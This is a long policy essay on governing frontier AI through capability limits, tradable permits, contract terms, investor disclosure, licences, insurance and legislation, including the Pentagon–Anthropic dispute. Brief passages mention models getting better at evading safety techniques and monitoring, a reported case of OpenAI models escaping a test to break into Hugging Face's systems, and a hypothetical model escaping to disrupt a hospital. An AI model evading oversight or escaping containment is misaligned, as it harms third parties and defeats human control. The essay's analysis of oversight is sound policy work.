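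Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty.

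Anthropic replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the later reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's general measure of capability, while o3 scored 149, so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

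Kaplan also objects that developers could avoid the limit at almost no cost, by changing their training to worsen the score without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z. An auditor would spot that trick, but detecting subtler ones would require reading the training code and data, and perhaps retraining the model to see what it can do.

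Even honest scores can mislead when models divide text differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide it into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their scores (average loss per token) are 1.0 and 0.71. Averaging over characters would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test.

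Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises of this kind contributed to recent incidents. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading closed models, the limit would roughly halve the pace of progress. The effect could be smaller, because developers would move staff and computing into whatever the limit didn't cover.

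These objections show that a perplexity limit is incomplete, but it could still be useful. Larsen and colleagues still support one if a reasonable third party enforces it. They worry most that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it, so they would also restrict research on those methods. Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit that combined these measures would be harder to game than one based on perplexity alone, but developers would have more to dispute when one measure rose and another didn't.

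### Why developers shouldn't trade catastrophic risk

A government could in theory turn any of these limits into a market by letting one developer buy another's unused allowance. Trading works for sulphur or carbon because total emissions matter much more than who emits them, but with AI it matters a great deal who holds the permits.

Suppose the government caps training at 10^27 operations a year and gives each of ten developers permits for 10^26. If one developer bought all the permits, it could train a single model with ten times as much computing as its original permits allowed. Total computing would be the same, but the most capable model would be far more capable. Trading would encourage this concentration, because the developer closest to a breakthrough would probably bid the most.

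Permits for risk itself would be no better. The risk a release adds depends on what others have already released. If no available AI model helps people make a pathogen, the first open model that does may add a great deal of risk, while a second, equally helpful model adds little, so cancelling the second release would not offset the first. No regulator could check that a seller had given up as much risk as the buyer took on, either.

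Even tons of sulphur were not fully interchangeable. Chan and colleagues found that trading in 2002 moved pollution from plants west of the Mississippi to the more crowded east. Damage to health was $2.4 billion higher than if each plant had used only its own permits, and that increase was about twelve times what trading saved.

Williams shows in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* that fixed limits can work better than tradable permits when the things being regulated are not perfect substitutes, even if the regulator requires more permits for more harmful units, in proportion to the expected benefit of reducing each. If the benefit of limiting one doesn't depend on the level of the other, trading is never the most efficient choice. Limits on a model's dangerous abilities should therefore apply to every developer separately. Trading makes more sense for something like the electricity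 that data centres draw from a shared grid, where the total is what matters.

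## Pressure from buyers, investors and contract terms

Customers and investors can set conditions for dealing with an AI developer, and a developer can set conditions for the people who use its model. These conditions don't need a new AI law, whereas taxes and caps need a government to decide how much risk is acceptable. But customers and investors mostly care about harm to themselves, so they press harder for a product that works than for one that is safe for other people.

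### How buyers pass on safety demands

A hospital that buys an AI system to draft letters to patients might use the contract to require the supplier to show its test results before delivery, let the hospital's auditors inspect its records, report any serious failure within three days, and carry insurance against such failures. If the supplier built its product on someone else's model, it would want the same promises from that model's developer, so the demands move up the supply chain. The hospital can stop paying if the supplier breaks these terms. The insurance requirement also brings in an insurer with its own reasons to inspect the supplier, although the AI insurance market is still small.

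Buyers' demands often don't reach the developer. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under draft federal terms, the company would have to vouch for its AI provider's compliance, although it uses the provider's model under a standard online agreement that it can't negotiate. Very large customers have more influence. Anthropic depends on a small number of customers and distribution channels, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for much of its revenue (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

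Even a powerful customer mainly asks for improvements it would pay for. For example, a developer might have 1,000 business customers, each of which expects to lose $80,000 a year to data leaks and wrong answers. Safety work that halved those losses would save the customers $40 million a year, so together they would gain from paying $30 million for it. Spending the same $30 million to halve an expected $100 million a year of harm to strangers would save society $50 million a year, but the customers would gain nothing unless the victims could sue them or the scandal damaged their business.

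### Federal purchasing rules

A government can demand protection for people outside the contract, and American rules do this to some extent. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects on the public and keep monitoring it. High-impact AI includes systems that help decide who gets government benefits. A companion memo, M-25-22, requires agencies to put certain terms in their AI contracts, including limits on using government data to train commercial models. In December 2025 the budget office added that contracts for language models must require truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

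The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has been writing a standard clause to carry out M-25-22. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March. The draft would have required contractors to disclose every AI system they used in performing a contract, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). It would also have required them to give the government an irrevocable right to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose", and would have overridden any conflicting terms, including a developer's own safety policy.

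In June, GSA proposed a softer version of the clause. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version drops that sweeping right, replaces a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models, and gives a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Most of these terms protect the government's data and its freedom to use what it buys, so a developer could meet them with a model that was very helpful to someone building a weapon.

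### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The GSA's first draft appeared on 6 March, the same day the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems over a similar demand. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still forbade using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

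Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of the dispute. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and the company refused on the 26th. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the removal order gave the department up to 180 days to comply.

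The contract itself gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic. Its full value of $200 million is about 1% of the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts at $16.8 billion. The designation had a much wider effect because it also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

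The Pentagon relied on two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

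Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

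The Pentagon has a fair point that an army can't rely on a supplier that might block an operation, but it could have bought from someone else without restricting what its contractors buy. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The technology trade association CCIA complains that the decision leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk.

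If the ruling stands, a developer that limits how the military may use its model risks losing business well beyond the military contract. Anthropic could afford that loss, but a smaller company might drop its limits. A refusal also does not necessarily prevent the use, because other suppliers may accept terms that Anthropic would not. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

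### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Investors in a private company can ask whatever they like before they commit money. When a company sells shares to the American public, securities law requires it to describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The company does this in a registration statement called an S-1, and shareholders can sue if the statement misstates or omits something material.

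Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Length is weak evidence of candour, though, because lawyers include every risk they can think of to protect the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

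The amendments to Anthropic's registration statement were more informative. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the relevant paragraph. In October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened. Anthropic said it had met the threshold in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

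Zinner found no separate announcement of this in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the risk of a shareholder lawsuit may have prompted the disclosure of a fact that matters to everyone. METR's review, published five days earlier, may also have contributed. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling. Anthropic did not publish the forecasts behind its decision, so investors can't check the decision.

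Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is because the law requires companies to disclose what could hurt the investment. A serious accident could hurt both groups, however. Anthropic warned that one at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, so its shareholders have some reason to want its rivals to be careful too.

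They have little power to act on it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects. But Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over that duty, which excludes accident victims.

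Pension and index funds own shares in nearly every large company, so a catastrophe that Anthropic caused would also damage the rest of their holdings. In theory, this makes them care more than most shareholders about harm to outsiders, at least when it reduces share prices. But they can't outvote the founders, and a fund that tracks an index can't easily sell its shares.

### Whether safety incidents move share prices

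Economists usually measure the effect of news on a company's value with an event study. They estimate how the share would have moved without the news and subtract that from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share normally follows the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. If α is zero and β is 1.5, a share that falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2% has an abnormal return of −2%.

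The evidence on AI safety is very thin, and there seems to be no published event study of safety incidents at frontier developers. Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November 2026, and Google's parent company earns so much from advertising that an AI accident may barely affect its share price. Researchers would also need many incidents to detect a small effect. If a share moves by about 3% a day for unrelated reasons and incidents lower its value by 1% on average, they would need about 35 incidents to distinguish the effect from chance ((1.96 × 3 / 1)² ≈ 35).

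In June, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a share sale by Anthropic would show whether safety measures raise or lower a company's value. The sale hasn't settled this. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on their first day although American share indexes were at seven-month lows. That first day came nine days after Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold. The disclosure clearly didn't frighten investors off, but faster research could also bring faster growth, and a single day's trading isn't enough to separate investors' view of the risk from their hopes for growth.

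Investors appear to react when customers might leave. In a 2021 study of cyberattacks on American companies, Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found that share prices fell by roughly 1% over three days when attackers took customers' financial information, with no significant fall when they did not. In February 2023 Google's parent lost about $100 billion in market value in one day, after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake made investors doubt that Google could compete, though it harmed nobody.

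### Model use licences

A developer can also put pressure on its users through a model use licence, which, unlike an official licence, doesn't require anyone to check the user or the model first.

The best-known kind is the Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, which lets people use and adapt a model for free but forbids certain uses. In 2022 BigScience, a large research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under a RAIL that forbids uses such as exploiting children, spreading false information to harm people, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shares an adapted version must pass on the same restrictions. Meta wrote its own terms for its Llama models, which forbid uses such as weapons development and attacks on critical infrastructure. They also require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, which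 mainly protects Meta from competitors.

Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with responsible AI licences by the end of 2023. Many of these were probably adaptations that inherited the terms of a few popular models. Some important developers have since chosen ordinary open-source licences, which don't forbid particular uses. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of earlier models, but released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under similar terms. Business users tend to prefer these licences because they raise fewer legal questions.

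No court appears to have enforced a restriction on harmful use in a licence for an open-weight model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said this broke its terms, but it could not recall the model. A few days later Meta said American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, although its terms generally forbade military use. A developer can waive its own restrictions at any time, but it cannot waive the conditions of a licence issued by a government.

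The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that many of these terms would hold up in court. Copyright protects human authorship, but a training process sets a model's weights. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, which may not include someone who got a copy from a third party. The developer has little to gain from suing a criminal who has no money, and the victims usually can't sue under a contract they never signed. Model use licences probably work better on established companies with legal departments than on the users most likely to build a weapon.

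Enforcement is much easier when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Microsoft sued a group in late 2024 for using stolen customer credentials to make harmful images with its AI service. It relied on laws against hacking and racketeering, among others, that would have applied regardless of its terms of use.

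## How markets and legislation can support each other

Microsoft's lawsuit relied more on existing laws than on the company's terms of use. The other market mechanisms also depend on law for much of their effect, though each requires different legal support.

| Mechanism | What the law has to supply | What tends to happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Liability for harm to strangers, and compulsory cover | Developers buy little cover, because other people bear much of the loss |
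| Verification | A minimum standard, and access to records and internal models | Verifiers can only check a company against its own promises |
| Investor pressure | A duty to disclose risks, with penalties for misleading investors | Investors learn of a danger when the company chooses |
| Licensing | Published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and an appeal | Officials can refuse one company what they allow another |

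Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, explains the need for a minimum standard in its plan for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The plan distinguishes whether a developer follows its published safety framework from whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework promises a test for biological weapons risk once a year. A developer that runs the test each year is following its framework, even if it releases a new model every month. An examiner can judge whether the framework is good enough only by comparing it with a standard that someone else has set.

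ARI would also have frontier developers file reports modeled on those that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Every quarter, developers would report how far AI had taken over their research, including how much computing ran without human direction and what share of the results people checked. They would have four business days to report a major change. Most of the reporting would be confidential, so it would inform the government more than investors. Public summaries would cover only safety, evaluation and human oversight.

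### What markets can give back

Supporters of private verification mainly value the technical skill it would bring. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that licensed verifiers would bring the industry's expertise, capacity and competitive incentives, and that the Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria. ARI thinks the government can build the expertise itself but may eventually have more examinations than it can carry out. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

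For now, a government institute could manage the examinations if it could pay enough to recruit the staff. If six developers each needed four examinations a year in each of five areas of risk, there would be 120 examinations a year. If each took one person half a year, the institute would need 60 full-time staff. With 20 developers, it would need 200.

Private bodies can also change their tests quickly. A verifier could add a new attack to its tests within a week, whereas a federal agency usually takes more than a year to change a binding rule. The law has to allow this by specifying the required result and letting verifiers choose how to test for it.

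Insurers could supply regulators with data on losses. Each insurer sees only its own clients' accidents and has a commercial reason to keep the details from rivals. If a flaw in one model led to a single claim at each of eight insurers, each might treat its claim as an isolated accident, while a regulator that received all eight reports would see a pattern. Congress could require insurers to submit these reports with clients' names removed.

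Developers' fees can pay for the work, but ARI would send all examination fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer.

### Responsible Care and the nuclear industry's inspectors

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the American industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a safety code that no outsider enforced, and required every member to adopt it.

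The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. For instance, the codes directed companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress. When the management scholars King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

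They used pollution reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. For every plant, they then calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

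Companies with high relative emissions were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large and well-known ones. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after the programme began than before, while non-members' improvement sped up.

King and Lenox are more confident that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. When they allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left the programme. Members may also have reported their pollution more fully at the start.

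In later work covering 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% but cut its accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours. A voluntary AI code might similarly do more to prevent failures that hurt developers and their customers than misuse that hurts other people.

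The nuclear industry's peer-review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had much stronger backing. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave its assessments of plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Reactor owners also had a financial reason to watch one another, because under the Price-Anderson Act they would share the cost of a large accident.

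The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His evidence is a detailed history without a control group, since no comparable American plants were outside the scheme. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry. So the contrast between the two industries doesn't prove that the regulator explains the difference, but it fits the Gujarat trial, where honest audits reduced pollution because a regulator could punish the plants.

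King later reached a similar view. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. By 2002, Responsible Care had itself moved in this direction by introducing a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

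Companies may need legal permission even to punish one another. Antitrust law often limits the penalties a trade association can impose, which is one reason the chemical association had so little power. Frontier developers would probably face the same obstacle if they agreed to cut off a rival that broke a shared limit on capability.

### The laws in force in 2026

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government opposed such laws because it feared they would slow AI development. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's law adds a compulsory yearly audit. All three laws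 also require reports on new models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

These laws make a safety framework more than a voluntary promise, because a company that ignores its own framework can face a penalty. But ARI objects that none of the laws ensures the framework is adequate. The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a large developer earns in minutes.

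Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to test the models itself or through independent experts. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

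The Act also combines binding duties with a voluntary code of practice. A developer may sign the code to help show that it complies, or show this another way. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and says they can count on "increased trust". Developers therefore benefit from signing, and the Commission can still act against those that don't.

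A 2024 EU directive strengthens liability by making producers of defective software, including AI, strictly liable for injuries and for damage to property that isn't used only for business. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Strict liability gives insurers a clearer risk to price, though a victim still has to show that the product was defective.

### The SAFE AI Act and the September Senate draft

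The SAFE AI Act would combine several of these elements in American law. House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy described it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Unlike METR at Anthropic or Transluce at OpenAI, these evaluators would not need the developer's invitation. They might still become too friendly with the people they work beside. ARI would rotate government examiners and restrict their ability to take jobs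 with the developers they examine, which seems a sensible addition.

Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That appears to include a model escaping from a test and breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. The rule fits less well when a model does what a criminal asks. Where it applies, it would give developers a reason to buy insurance, but a developer without the assets to pay for all the harm it might cause would still consider only part of that harm unless Congress also made insurance compulsory.

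The most unusual provision would limit the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, may grow. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The provision would supply the enforcement missing from OpenAI's proposal for common limits. CAISI would still need a measure that developers could not easily game, and Anthropic's objections to perplexity as a measure show how hard one is to find.

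Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three main bills but criticise its timetable. The power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the routine tests might not start until July 2028.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a different bill in September. According to Stan, who cites a Reuters report, its duty of care would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Developers could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block their models. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following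 week. No such bill was among the three that Hashim and colleagues took seriously in December.

A statutory duty of care would help victims and insurers by making clear that a developer must take reasonable care not to harm strangers. But judges would have to decide after an accident which precautions were reasonable, with little established practice to guide them. Published safety standards would make the duty more predictable, provided meeting them did not automatically excuse a developer that knew of a further danger.

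### Supplement or substitute

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute would rely mostly on existing laws, the courts and voluntary standards. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI-specific rules. His best argument is that legislators know little about a technology that changes every few months, and may lock a mistaken rule into law. Courts and voluntary bodies can adjust case by case. That works reasonably well for frequent, moderate harms, but it is much less reassuring for a catastrophe, after which nobody may be able to correct the mistake or pay for the damage.

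ARI and several consumer groups take the opposite view. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026) on 16 September, organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They described voluntary transparency as a step forward that goes "only as far as tech companies will allow". ARI would let private verifiers assist government examiners, but never set the standards or impose penalties.

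OpenAI has moved towards this position. In March 2025 it suggested that companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. It has since endorsed compulsory outside review and common limits on capability. Compulsory review is still less damaging to OpenAI than the government refusing it a licence would be, which may be why Sam Altman came to oppose licensing.

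People disagree about whether voluntary schemes prepare the way for binding rules or delay them. Private insurance of steam boilers prepared the way for state codes, but Hashim warns that Anthropic's weak draft bill could forestall stronger regulation later. Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government saw as unsafe or untrustworthy, so a code may partly be an attempt to calm critics.

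Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the terms of the scheme. Legislators can learn what access an inspector needs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments with embedded evaluators, especially when the evaluators publish what the companies refused them. If a scheme reports only successes, legislators learn little from it and have an excuse to wait. According to ARI, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years, which is a good reason to put an end date on any voluntary arrangement.

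### Federal override of state law

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on frontier model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that victims could still have sued under ordinary state law, and states could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI. It also notes that 36 state attorneys general had opposed a broader federal ban on state AI rules in November 2025.

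Supporters of an override reasonably complain about duplication. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can effectively set the rule for every state. If ten states each required their own $5 million annual audit, a developer would pay $50 million a year for much the same information. Few states could recruit the specialists to read ten such reports, or get access to classified tests.

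Opponents reply that states acted while Congress did not, and that a weak federal law would leave people with less protection than they have now. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because the override was too broad. The group supported the July version after the sponsors narrowed the override to the catastrophic risks that the bill covered, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

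ARI proposes a compromise in which complying with a federal rule would also satisfy a state rule, but only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. For example, a federal duty to report an incident within 72 hours would replace California's 15-day duty, but not a state's 24-hour one. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that a federal law without binding standards and independent checks should not override any state law on frontier AI. The compromise would remove most duplication without lowering protection, although developers would still face different rules in states that chose stricter ones.

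### One model release under a combined design

ARI expects government to do all the examining at first. In a second phase, a government team and a private verifier would both examine each developer. The example below starts from that phase and adds two features from other proposals, a release licence and compulsory insurance.

Before training a model, the developer publishes a framework for handling dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In it, the developer promises that only vetted security companies will be able to use the model if it can break into well-defended networks. The Commerce Department decides whether that promise meets the federal minimum.

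The developer then has to buy $2 billion of liability cover. An insurer inspects the developer's security and offers a premium of $160 million a year, or $120 million if the developer disconnects its test computers from the internet. Disconnecting them costs $25 million a year, so the developer does it to save $40 million on the premium.

Once the model is trained, the government team tests it for dangerous abilities, using classified information where necessary. A licensed verifier that the developer chooses checks whether the developer has followed its framework, and the regulator pays the verifier from the fee fund. If each examiner has a 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw and they miss flaws independently, at least one of them will notice it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4² = 0.84). Two examiners who use the same tests would do little better than one.

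Suppose the government team gets past the model's safeguards with a method that the verifier didn't try. The regulator reviews why the two results differ, and the developer holds the model back while it repairs the safeguards. A Commerce Department official then has 30 days to approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions. The official approves release to vetted customers and gives written reasons, which the developer can challenge in court.

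Two months later, the model escapes from a customer's test system and disrupts a hospital's computers. The developer reports this to the regulator, and the Commerce Secretary orders the model offline immediately. Under ARI's rules, the order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. To extend it, the court must find substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent.

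The hospital sues the developer, which gets no immunity from having passed its examinations. The insurer pays the claim, raises the premium and sends the details to the regulator, which uses them to tighten the standard for test systems. If the developer is publicly traded and the loss is material, it must also tell its investors.

The lawsuit and the insurance work here because the hospital's losses are well below $2 billion. If the model had instead helped someone start an epidemic, the insurance would have paid for only a tiny part of the harm. Preventing the epidemic would have depended mainly on whether the examiners found the danger before release and whether the official was willing to refuse the licence.
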